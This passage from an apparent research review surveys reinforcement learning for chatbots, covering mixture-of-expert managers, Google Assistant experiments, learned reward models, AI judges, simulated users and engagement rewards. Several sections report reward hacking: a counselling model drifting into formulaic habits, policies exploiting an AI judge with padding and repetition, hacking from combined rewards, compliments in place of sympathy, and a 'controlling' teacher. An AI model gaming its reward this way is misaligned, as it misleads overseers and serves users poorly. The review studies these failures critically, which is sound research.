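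The session-level policy's reward for a goal is the average of the rewards for the turns spent on it. If a goal lasts three turns with rewards of 30, 42 and 36, the policy receives 36. It would also receive 36 for a six-turn goal with the same average, whereas summing the rewards would give the longer goal twice as much. Averaging removes the direct incentive to drag out a topic. The 2018 dialogue-act system had this incentive because most of its reward was for length.

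Xu and colleagues trained both policies in conversations with a simulated user, which was another fixed network. Each side sent eight messages. To evaluate the systems, people held 50 conversations with each one, also eight turns long, and three annotators judged the transcripts. The length column gives the average number of turns before the bot became dull or repetitive, using rules like those of the 2016 self-play study.

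| System | Coherence within a topic (0–2) | Appropriate replies | Engaging conversations | Length (maximum 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, imitation only | 0.54 | 43% | 20% | 5.04 |
| Two levels of latent variables, imitation only | 0.68 | 43% | 28% | 7.30 |
| Reinforcement learning on a 50-state graph | 0.60 | 39% | 22% | 7.86 |
| New graph without goals | 0.93 | 56% | 34% | 8.00 |
| New graph with goals | 1.03 | 59% | 48% | 8.00 |

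The new graph clearly improved on the older systems. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement, because the policy trained on a much cruder graph did no better than imitation. That policy's conversations lasted almost the full eight turns, yet the annotators found only 22% of them engaging. The study did not test the new graph with an untrained policy, so it cannot show how much the training contributed beyond the graph.

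The evidence for the extra level is weaker. The share of engaging conversations was 48% with goals and 34% without them, or roughly 24 against 17 conversations out of 50, and chance could produce a gap of that size. Removing the goals also removed the $\text{close}$ term from the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the goals. All the systems seldom changed the subject on their own initiative, even the one with a session-level policy to manage topics, so Xu and colleagues did not rate the transitions between topics. This is unsurprising for their own bot, since its session-level policy could choose only among goals already linked to the latest messages.

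### Experts with one trait each

In *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues, 2022), the manager bases its decision on complete messages rather than on a phrase that only hints at what the bot will say.

The Google researchers began with a base model much like VHRED and weakened the training term that pulls the two distributions over the latent vector together, so that different vectors would produce clearly different messages. Each expert uses the base model's encoder and decoder but has its own distribution over the latent vector. REINFORCE trains this distribution to raise a single score for the expert's next message, with a discount factor of 0, so the expert does no planning. Six experts each specialise in one tone: positive, negative, joyful, optimistic, angry or sad. Of the other three, one asks questions, one matches the person's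 sentiment, and one moves away from what has already been said.

At every turn, the experts and the base model each propose a message, and the manager picks one based on the encoded conversation and the proposals. Because it chooses among complete messages, it can reject an angry or irrelevant one, whereas VHRL's manager chooses a vector before any words are generated. There are also few enough proposals for a Q-network to estimate the return of each.

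The experts take care of the bot's traits, which leaves the manager's reward free to concentrate on the person:

$$r = 0.75\,\ell(x') + 0.25\,\big(\ell(x') - \bar\ell\,\big).$$

The term $\ell(x')$ is the sentiment of the person's next message, from −1 to 1, and $\bar\ell$ is a weighted average of the sentiment earlier in the conversation. The two weights add up to 1, so the formula simplifies to $r = \ell(x') - 0.25\,\bar\ell$. If the next message scores 0.6, the reward is 0.55 when the earlier average was 0.2, and 0.70 when it was −0.4. The manager cannot change the earlier average, so the message that draws the most positive reply always gives the highest immediate reward.

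### The comparison with VHRL

Chow and colleagues compared their managers with earlier methods, which they rebuilt with Transformer networks and trained on the same Reddit conversations. Each bot talked for up to five turns with DialoGPT, a language model that simulated the user. The table gives averages over 100 conversations, with standard deviations for sentiment. Perplexity is lower when DialoGPT assigns a higher probability to the bot's final message, so lower values suggest more natural text.

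| System | User's overall sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, manager trained with a model of the user | 0.12 ± 0.15 | 83 |
| Experts, manager trained with cautious offline Q-learning | 0.09 ± 0.16 | 75 |
| Experts, manager trained with plain Q-learning | 0.04 ± 0.10 | 79 |
| Base model alone | −0.05 ± 0.07 | 81 |
| VHRL | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 135 |
| Word-level learning with a KL penalty | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 109 |
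| Word-level REINFORCE | −0.26 ± 0.12 | 169 |

The best manager first trained on recorded conversations to predict what the user would say next, then learned from simulated continuations. It scored 0.07 higher than VHRL on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviations are large and the two systems' scores overlap heavily, so many individual conversations with VHRL went better than many with the experts. Sampling noise alone would probably not produce a gap of 0.07 between averages over 100 independent conversations, but a difference between two training runs might.

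On a second dataset, of film dialogue, the cautious offline manager scored highest, at 0.17, while the manager that used a model of the user scored 0.13. VHRL scored −0.07 and word-level REINFORCE −0.35. The order of the managers is therefore uncertain, but the experts scored higher than VHRL on both datasets.

This was not an even contest. VHRL and the word-level methods had to optimise the bot's own traits as well as the user's sentiment, and the test counted only the user's sentiment. Chow and colleagues present the narrower reward as an advantage of their design, which is fair, but it means that the scores do not isolate the effect of the hierarchy. DialoGPT also served as both the user and the judge of fluency. In the May 2022 version of the paper, no human raters took part in the comparison, so it shows which bot kept a language model cheerful. (Simulated users have faults of their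 own.)

Word-level REINFORCE could learn single traits. Chow and colleagues trained a separate word-level model for each of the nine traits on the Reddit data, and seven of these models scored higher than the corresponding experts. The question model, for example, scored 0.99 and the question expert 0.91. The word-level method fell behind when it had to optimise several rewards over a whole conversation, which fits Saleh and colleagues' finding that it could match VHRL on tone but not on repetition.

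### A test of planning

Choosing the message that will get the most cheerful immediate answer requires no planning. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023) tested whether planning helped. They simplified the reward to the sentiment of the user's next message and had ten models (nine experts and the base model) write five candidates each, which gave the manager 50 messages to choose from.

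The most useful comparison was with a manager trained to maximise only the next reward, using a discount factor of 0. The other managers used 0.8. The figures below are average returns over 100 conversations with DialoGPT, for managers that also predicted the user's next message when scoring the candidates.

| Manager | Reddit | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | 4.30 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.17 |
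| Best standard offline method | 4.25 ± 0.12 | 1.47 ± 0.15 |
| SAIQL (learns from all the experts' candidates) | 4.65 ± 0.06 | 2.61 ± 0.24 |
| FtLE (estimates the value of following each expert) | 4.59 ± 0.07 | 3.51 ± 0.19 |
| MoE-VRL (learns when to switch experts) | 4.46 ± 0.10 | 3.62 ± 0.17 |

(The errors here are standard errors. Five sentiment scores between −1 and 1 could give a return of at most 3.36 with this discount factor, so the published returns must use some other scale. They are still comparable with one another.)

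The standard methods gained nothing measurable from looking ahead, and Gupta and colleagues wondered whether they were helping with planning. Only the managers that took account of the separate experts during training beat the short-sighted manager, by up to 8% on Reddit and by a factor of almost three on film dialogue. This is some of the better evidence that a hierarchy can help with delayed rewards in conversation. It would be stronger if the reward had been something people value and the user had been human.

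The study's human ratings do not settle the matter. Eighty workers gave about 600 ratings of conversations between the bots and the simulated user, scoring fluency and positive sentiment each from 0 to 1.

| Manager | Fluency | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| KL penalty | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Best standard offline method | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SAIQL | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| FtLE | 0.88 | 0.76 |
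| MoE-VRL | 0.72 | 0.70 |

FtLE came first on both measures, but the best standard method beat the other two expert-based managers on both. SAIQL had the highest return on Reddit and the lowest human sentiment rating of all the managers trained by reinforcement learning. The published ratings leave out the short-sighted manager, so they cannot show whether people notice the benefit of planning. The sentiment rating also measured whether the conversation was positive, which is the proxy itself, and raters were not asked whether the conversation was good.

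The sample conversations suggest that the replies were often incoherent. FtLE's bot told the user that its commute took "an hour and 8.5 hours because I live near a very scenic city". Each phrase is ordinary English, but the sentence makes no sense. Gupta and colleagues note that their experiments used small language models and that larger models tend to be more coherent.

### Animal conversations on Google Assistant

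A live test with real users avoids the problem of the simulated user. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) ran one on Google Assistant in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*. The conversations covered a single subject, animals, and began when a user asked something like "How does a lion sound?" The assistant's only task was to keep the user interested, so these conversations raise the same reward problem as open-domain dialogue.

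The content came from a set of content providers, not a language model. At each turn, they offered candidates such as facts, news snippets, animal sounds, quizzes and questions. The manager picked one, then chose again from a new set, until it had enough for a reply. A separate module joined the pieces into fluent text. MILABOT had also chosen among ready-made candidates, but it sent a single one as its whole reply.

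The manager learned by Q-learning, with the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\in C(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

where $C(s')$ is the set of candidates on offer in the next state. In the offline chatbots of 2019, the maximum ran over the same 20,000 words at every step. Here the candidates depend on the conversation, so the network has to judge each one by its content and cannot learn a value for a fixed position in a list. The rewards came from crowdworkers' ratings, which ran from −3 to 7, of conversations held by an earlier manager that had learned only from labelled examples. The new manager therefore learned offline too.

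The live test ran in December 2021 and January 2022. It randomly assigned users to the supervised Transformer already in use (the control) or to one of eight managers trained by reinforcement learning. The best of the eight, SAQL-RNN, used a recurrent network to summarise the conversation. The table compares it with the control.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Conversation length | +30% |
| Cooperative replies to the assistant's questions | +8% |
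| Cooperation rate | −9.5% |
| Explicit positive feedback, such as "Thank you, Google" | +32% |
| Explicit negative feedback, such as "Stop" | −18% |

(The paper's text gives the increase in length as 32%, but its results table gives 30%.)

The increase in length is hard to interpret on its own. The assistant ended 20% more turns with a question, and VHRL's experiments had shown that questions can prolong a chat that people rate poorly. Cooperative replies rose much less than length, and refusals rose a lot. Cohen and Boutilier (2023), in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations*, explain that the new manager took more risks by suggesting a different animal or kind of content. Users often declined the suggestion but kept talking about animals.

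The explicit feedback is better evidence that the system was not just keeping users talking. If the figures count feedback per conversation, positive comments rose about as much as conversation length, so their rate per turn barely changed, while negative comments per turn fell by more than a third. Such comments are at least ten times rarer than other messages, so they reflect the views of a minority of users.

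The new manager also used 26% more distinct content providers per conversation and chose 31% more facts. Cohen and Boutilier compare how the two managers respond when a user turns down an offer to hear about "today's animal". The supervised manager goes back to animal sounds, which satisfy the user straight away. The new one introduces more varied content, including fun facts, which can lead to a longer discussion, the kind of delayed benefit that reinforcement learning is supposed to find.

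SAQL-RNN was the best of eight, so chance probably inflated its results a little. A more serious concern is that raters gave it the lowest score in a separate evaluation. If Google had used those ratings to choose which manager to release, it would have rejected the one that did best with users. The reward also came from ratings, and it is unclear why optimising them produced a manager that raters disliked and users seemed to prefer. Perhaps someone judging a conversation from outside penalises a rejected suggestion more than the user who rejected it does.

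### What a short list prevents

Choosing among finished messages, as MILABOT did, rules out exploits such as the question fragments that Batch Q produced in 2019, unless one of the candidates is already nonsense.

Short lists also make the value estimates more reliable. In the earlier example, 20,000 words were all really worth 0.5, but the highest estimate was about 0.90, an overestimate of about 0.40. With errors of the same size, the highest estimate will be too high by an average of 0.22 with 50 candidates and 0.15 with 10.

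The candidate list does not correct the reward. For example, if a person writes "My dog died last week", the manager might have three candidate replies, each with a prediction of how positive the person's answer will be.

| Candidate | Predicted sentiment |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" | −0.3 |
| "That's hard. Do you want to talk about it?" | −0.2 |
| "You seem like such a kind owner!" | 0.4 |

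All three replies are fluent, and the predictions may be accurate, since people tend to thank someone for a compliment. A manager rewarded for sentiment will pick the compliment even if most people would prefer one of the questions. If it does so in every sad conversation, it is reward hacking, which is harder to notice in fluent replies than in a string of question words. A manager can also come to rely on a few experts. In the 2023 study, the weakest of the standard methods chose a small number of experts far more often than the rest.

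The other drawback, which MILABOT shared, is that the bot can say only what is on the list. In one of the 2022 sample conversations, a person hoped that their friend had had a good Christmas. The question expert proposed "how 's your day going?", "how are you liking it so far ?" and "i have no idea what it 's about ?", and no manager could choose a good reply from those. Google Assistant's content providers gave its designers control over the source and correctness of every fact, but confined the conversation to the providers' material.

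A longer list is more likely to contain a good reply, but also more likely to contain one that the reward overvalues. Suppose each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being good and a 2% chance of being a bad reply with a very high score.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one good reply | Chance of at least one overvalued bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 64% |

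Going from 10 candidates to 50 adds almost nothing to the chance of having a good reply, but it more than triples the chance of including a bad one that the manager will choose over a good one. It also takes more computation, because the system has to write 50 messages to send one. Real candidates from the same model resemble one another, so the true figures would rise more slowly, but they would still rise.

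In 2023, Cohen and Boutilier said they were exploring reinforcement learning as a way to make large language models plan ahead in conversation. Such a model can reply on almost any subject, but its designers can no longer be sure that every sentence comes from a source they chose.

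## Learned reward models, AI judges and simulated users, 2022–2026

Training a large language model by reinforcement learning requires scoring its replies, and nobody has found a formula for deciding which of two sensible replies is better. People can usually say which they prefer, however, and a network can learn to predict their choices. Such networks, called reward models, largely replaced hand-written rewards. Researchers also began to use language models as judges and simulated users, which removed people from much of the training and testing.

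### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual reward model takes its form from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. It gives every reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. If $y^+$ is the reply that a person preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the model assumes that

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

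A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, and a lead of two points means 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can learn to reward qualities that the annotators could not have put into words, as well as anything else that tends to accompany preferred replies, such as length. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring replies, and many of those it finds are unlike any that the annotators compared.

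### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search goes on. They used instruction-following models from the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are out of date, but later researchers still use their test for reward hacking. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then trained the policy against one of the smaller models.

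The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score $R$ followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}]},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. All the improvement has gone by the time the policy is $e$ (about 2.7) times as far away. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, quality peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$, drops to 0.98 at $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 7.4$.

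The same problem arises when a system writes $n$ replies and sends the one with the highest score. Quality then follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true quality. Each extra point of score then adds half a point of true quality on average, so true quality should still rise, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that something else is wrong. One likely cause is systematic error on unfamiliar replies, since a policy keeps producing them during training.

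Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline.

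### A counselling chatbot that learned to say "Okay"

A much more recent experiment shows the rise and fall in dialogue. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Training ran for 200 steps using a variant of GRPO, with 16 replies to each prompt.

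They measured quality with MindEval, a test of mental-health support in which one language model plays the patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter.

The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Other patterns spread too, such as asking several questions at once, offering two options, and restating the person's words at length before getting to the point. By the end, over 90% of replies contained at least one of 20 such patterns, and the average reply contained more than four.

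In one sample, a person says that they met their wife after her dental appointment and had ice cream. The trained model praises the way they "framed it" and asks "What was she like on that first date?", mistaking a married couple's afternoon for their first date. In another, the person admits that irritation "kinda took over". The reply runs to several paragraphs and lists three exercises for a family brunch.

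Most of these habits are harmless if they occur only once. The reward model scored one reply at a time, so it could not detect that the policy opened most of its replies the same way. Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer training conversations would fix this. The chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones. Every word in these replies then received credit according to their average score. The MindEval score still rose and fell while the reward kept climbing, and several of the same habits appeared. Showing the reward model the whole conversation does not help if it has not learned to penalise repetition.

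### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a remedy, Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties for habits as they appear.

1. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the replies that scored above the average for their prompt, since training is about to reinforce those.
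2. It describes a habit in one or two sentences, and the program adds at most one new penalty to the active list. A check removes any that duplicate existing penalties.
3. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list.
4. The program drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

If a reply shows $n_t$ of the habits on the list at step $t$, its reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y),$$

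where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. A reply that scores 1.6 but has two of the habits ends up with 0.6, below a plain reply that scores 0.9.

The table compares MindEval scores with and without the penalties. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Criterion | Reward model only, at its best | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
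| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Natural communication declined most without penalties and also benefited most from them. But the method can only react to exploits, not prevent them. Under Dynalize, the "Okay" openings spread as they had before until a penalty explicitly covered them. The overall score also fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the last step, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

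As an alternative, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a high-scoring reply that had none of the habits with one that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models predicted human choices on test pairs with almost equal accuracy (78.5% and 78.6%), so this standard check gives little indication of how well a reward model will hold up under optimisation.

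Dynalize was tested only on simulated patients, and the same language model wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations. The penalties also raised scores from two other judge models, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, but those models rated the same simulated conversations. Psychologists' preferences shaped the reward, but no psychologist or patient rated the result.

### Exploiting an AI judge

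A language model can also act as the judge, following written instructions instead of learning from thousands of comparisons. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* used this kind of reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The judge compared each generated message with the real one, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real message.

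The researchers had also considered rewarding style and intention, but even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, agreed only weakly with human annotators on those qualities. The correlations were about 0.35, compared with above 0.5 for meaning and information. For cost reasons, they used a 3-billion-parameter judge in training, identical to the model the policy started from.

The policy found several ways to raise its score:

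- very long replies
- needless reaffirmation of what the other speaker had said
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns.

The judge's instructions probably encouraged some of these exploits. A message is more likely to contain what the real person said if it is long and covers many possibilities, or if it gives alternatives in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, but a reward based on length introduced new ones. All of the exploits worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. But nobody trained a policy against that judge, so the experiment cannot show whether one would eventually have found its weaknesses.

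Letting the model write out its reasoning before each message made the exploitation worse. The judge's score reached about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without. The next table shows the average log-probability that each model gave to real human messages (closer to zero is better) and how often two annotators preferred its message to the real one.

| Training | Log-probability of real messages | Wins against the real message |
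|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning, with reward for predicting the real message | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The last method rewards a line of reasoning $z$ by $\log p(y\mid x,z)$, the log-probability the model gives the real message $y$ after reasoning. Padding the reasoning does not in itself increase the reward, which depends on the probability of the words the person used. This suits a simulator, which is meant to talk like people. It would only teach a chatbot to imitate people better, and the replies people are likely to give are not always good.

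### Does adding more rewards help?

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that combining rewards can create a new exploit even when each reward is sound. VHRL's designers had hoped that a mixture of five rewards would be harder to exploit than any one of them.

Their clearest case is mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. A short, correctly formatted wrong answer scores 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1. When every answer in a group of samples is wrong, they all receive zero for correctness, so that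 reward no longer affects how they compare with each other. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 56% before training to 38% at the end.

Yuan and colleagues recalculate the reward weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. This raised average accuracy to 61%, although the format score dropped from 94% to 70%.

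The benefit almost disappeared in the experiment closest to open-ended dialogue, where a learned reward model scored replies for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Adaptive weights raised the average of the three scores from 78.9 to 79.5 for one model and from 81.0 to 81.6 for another. The scores tended to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct. The same reward model produced all three scores in both training and testing, and a bias shared by all three would not show up as an imbalance. Yuan and colleagues caution that their method does not validate the rewards.

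### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for positive sentiment in people's replies. A simulated user can output a simulated emotional state after every message, which gives the learner a much denser signal. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way.

Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, a language model works through how this person would react, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and its reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

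Training used 500 scenarios in which someone seeks support. The table gives average final emotion scores on two tests: the Sentient Benchmark, which tests emotional-support conversations with the same kind of simulated user, and a separate test of everyday chat. A conversation failed if it ended with a score below 10. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

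| Model | Support score | Support failures | Chat score | Chat failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| PPO, reasoning before each reply | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 | 17% |

The small model caught up with GPT-4o on emotional support but stayed 19 points behind in everyday chat, so much of what it learned was specific to comforting people. The researchers also tried a more reserved simulated user that accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. Training with this user gave worse results, even when the same user was used for testing (for the model with reasoning, 44.7 against 59.6). They suggest that a model has little to learn from early in training if it almost never gets a good reaction.

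Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in emotion from explicit reasoning about the persona and the conversation. This makes the score traceable, but there is no actual feeling to check it against, and a chatbot trained on such scores learns what satisfies the simulator's rules. In the later *EIBench* (2026), for example, the model that plays an upset user must choose changes in "anger" and "trust" from fixed ranges, such as 1 to 2 points for a token gesture and 6 to 8 for a reply that shifts the user's stance. Its instructions also forbid it to calm down after a single nice line.

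During RLVER's training, the chatbot began to offer praise and express deep empathy more often, but it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues argue that the chatbot did not exploit the reward, since the improvement did not come from longer replies, but this rules out only one exploit. In their published example, the simulated user's hidden goal is to receive sincere praise, so flattery would have been the correct answer. By default, the same language model played the user in training and testing, and the reported experiments included no real users.

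Later projects use more elaborate rewards. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) adds a second reward for cognitive growth, on the view that relief alone is too narrow a goal. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the scoring criteria from turn to turn, because someone who has just begun to talk needs different support from someone ready to make a plan. Its ethics statement warns that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive.

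### Curiosity about the user

A chatbot can also earn reward for finding out whom it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested this with a simulated teacher and student. Each student preferred either stories or hands-on activities, and the teacher did not know which. After every turn, a separate model read the conversation and estimated the probability $b_t(u^*)$ of the student's true preference $u^*$. The teacher received the usual reward from a learned model at the end, plus a bonus at each turn for the improvement in that estimate:

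$$b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*).$$

Because each bonus is the new estimate minus the previous one, the teacher earns nothing for turns that leave the estimate unchanged. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 when the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and stays there for two more turns. The bonuses are 0.4, 0 and 0. If the bonus were instead the estimate minus the 0.5 expected from a random guess, $b_{t+1}(u^*) - 0.5$, the teacher would get 0.4 on every turn. Wan and colleagues also tried that version, and the teacher learned to prolong the conversations at the expense of their quality.

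They compared each version with a teacher trained without any bonus. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the better of two conversations.

| Bonus | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the estimate | 75% | 40% |
| Improvement in its logarithm | 74% | 57.5% |
| Estimate's lead over a guess, every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

The logarithmic bonus did best overall. The quality comparison favoured the teacher without a bonus, whose reward model had learned from preferences from the same judging prompt.

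Another version rewarded the separate model for certainty, whether or not it was right. The teacher then pushed students towards one type. In a sample conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities after the student said they preferred stories. The researchers call this "controlling behavior". A person who goes along with such a teacher would make the estimate look increasingly accurate, so a reward for knowing the user needs some independent record of what the user wants. The experiment had this record because the program had assigned the preference, but there is usually none for a real person.

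All the students were language models, with only two possible preferences. The study shows that the bonus can teach a model to ask early and adapt, but it did not test whether people would enjoy the questions.

### When real people replace the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training an assistant with a simulated user makes it more helpful to real users. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another started from the same network but was trained to imitate the user's side of real chats with ChatGPT models. AI judges scored each simulated conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0–100.

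| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with imitation-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Imitation-trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of choices, which is no better than chance, even though it had gained 20 points with the simulator. The assistant trained with the imitation-trained simulator won 58.1% of choices against the untrained one and 57.3% against the role-play version.

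On a benchmark of real requests, a larger imitation-trained simulator gave a significant improvement, but a larger role-playing model did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user. Real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed, and an assistant trained only on tidy, cooperative messages is unprepared for this.

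Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and seldom complained about mistakes. They also rated the service more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the assistant was, for example, exceeded people's by 55% of the rating scale. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76, against 93 for people compared with one another.

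One simulator trained on real chat messages, much like Suh and colleagues' successful one, scored only 62 on this index, below many models given simple instructions. Learning from real users therefore does not guarantee realism in kinds of conversation outside the training data. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators lacked some common human behaviours and showed others that people did not. None of these three studies covers companionship or casual chat, where there is even less of a task to guide a simulator.

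The phrase "human evaluation" can obscure the use of simulated users. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked 50 sets of conversations, but GPT-5 had played the person seeking support. Annotators can recognise a clumsy or tactless reply in such a transcript, but they cannot report whether it comforted anyone, because no real person received it.

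Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, since a chatbot that repeats itself or misreads a simple remark with a simulator will do so with people too. Testing a chatbot with a simulator not used in its training is also an easy way to catch exploits, as Suh and colleagues' scores show. But a simulator cannot show whether a person is bored and too polite to mention it, whether they followed the advice, or whether they now talk to the chatbot instead of their friends. That last change could take months to appear, and the simulated conversations in RLVER and MindEval ended after ten turns.

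## User engagement and user approval as rewards in deployed chatbots, 2023–2026

A company with a popular chatbot can use data from real users instead of simulated ones. It can record, at almost no cost, whether they continue or abandon a chat, ask for a different reply, or press a reaction button. The 2019 experiments with laughter and sentiment used a small record of such behaviour, but from 2023 companies trained reward models on millions of examples.

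### Chai: will the user write back?

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research used engagement as a reward. Users of its app talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers derived three kinds of label from users' behaviour.

- **Continuation:** a reply was a success if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. If that number is two, the last two replies of every conversation are failures.
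- **Retry:** a reply was a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one.
- **Stars:** the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The continuation label is crude because it counts the last replies as failures even when the user leaves for an unrelated reason, such as their bus arriving. Such accidents average out over millions of conversations, but a friendly "good night" is usually one of the last replies, so the reward model learns to score it badly.

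The reward models were GPT-2 networks with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. At each turn it generated four replies, and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest.

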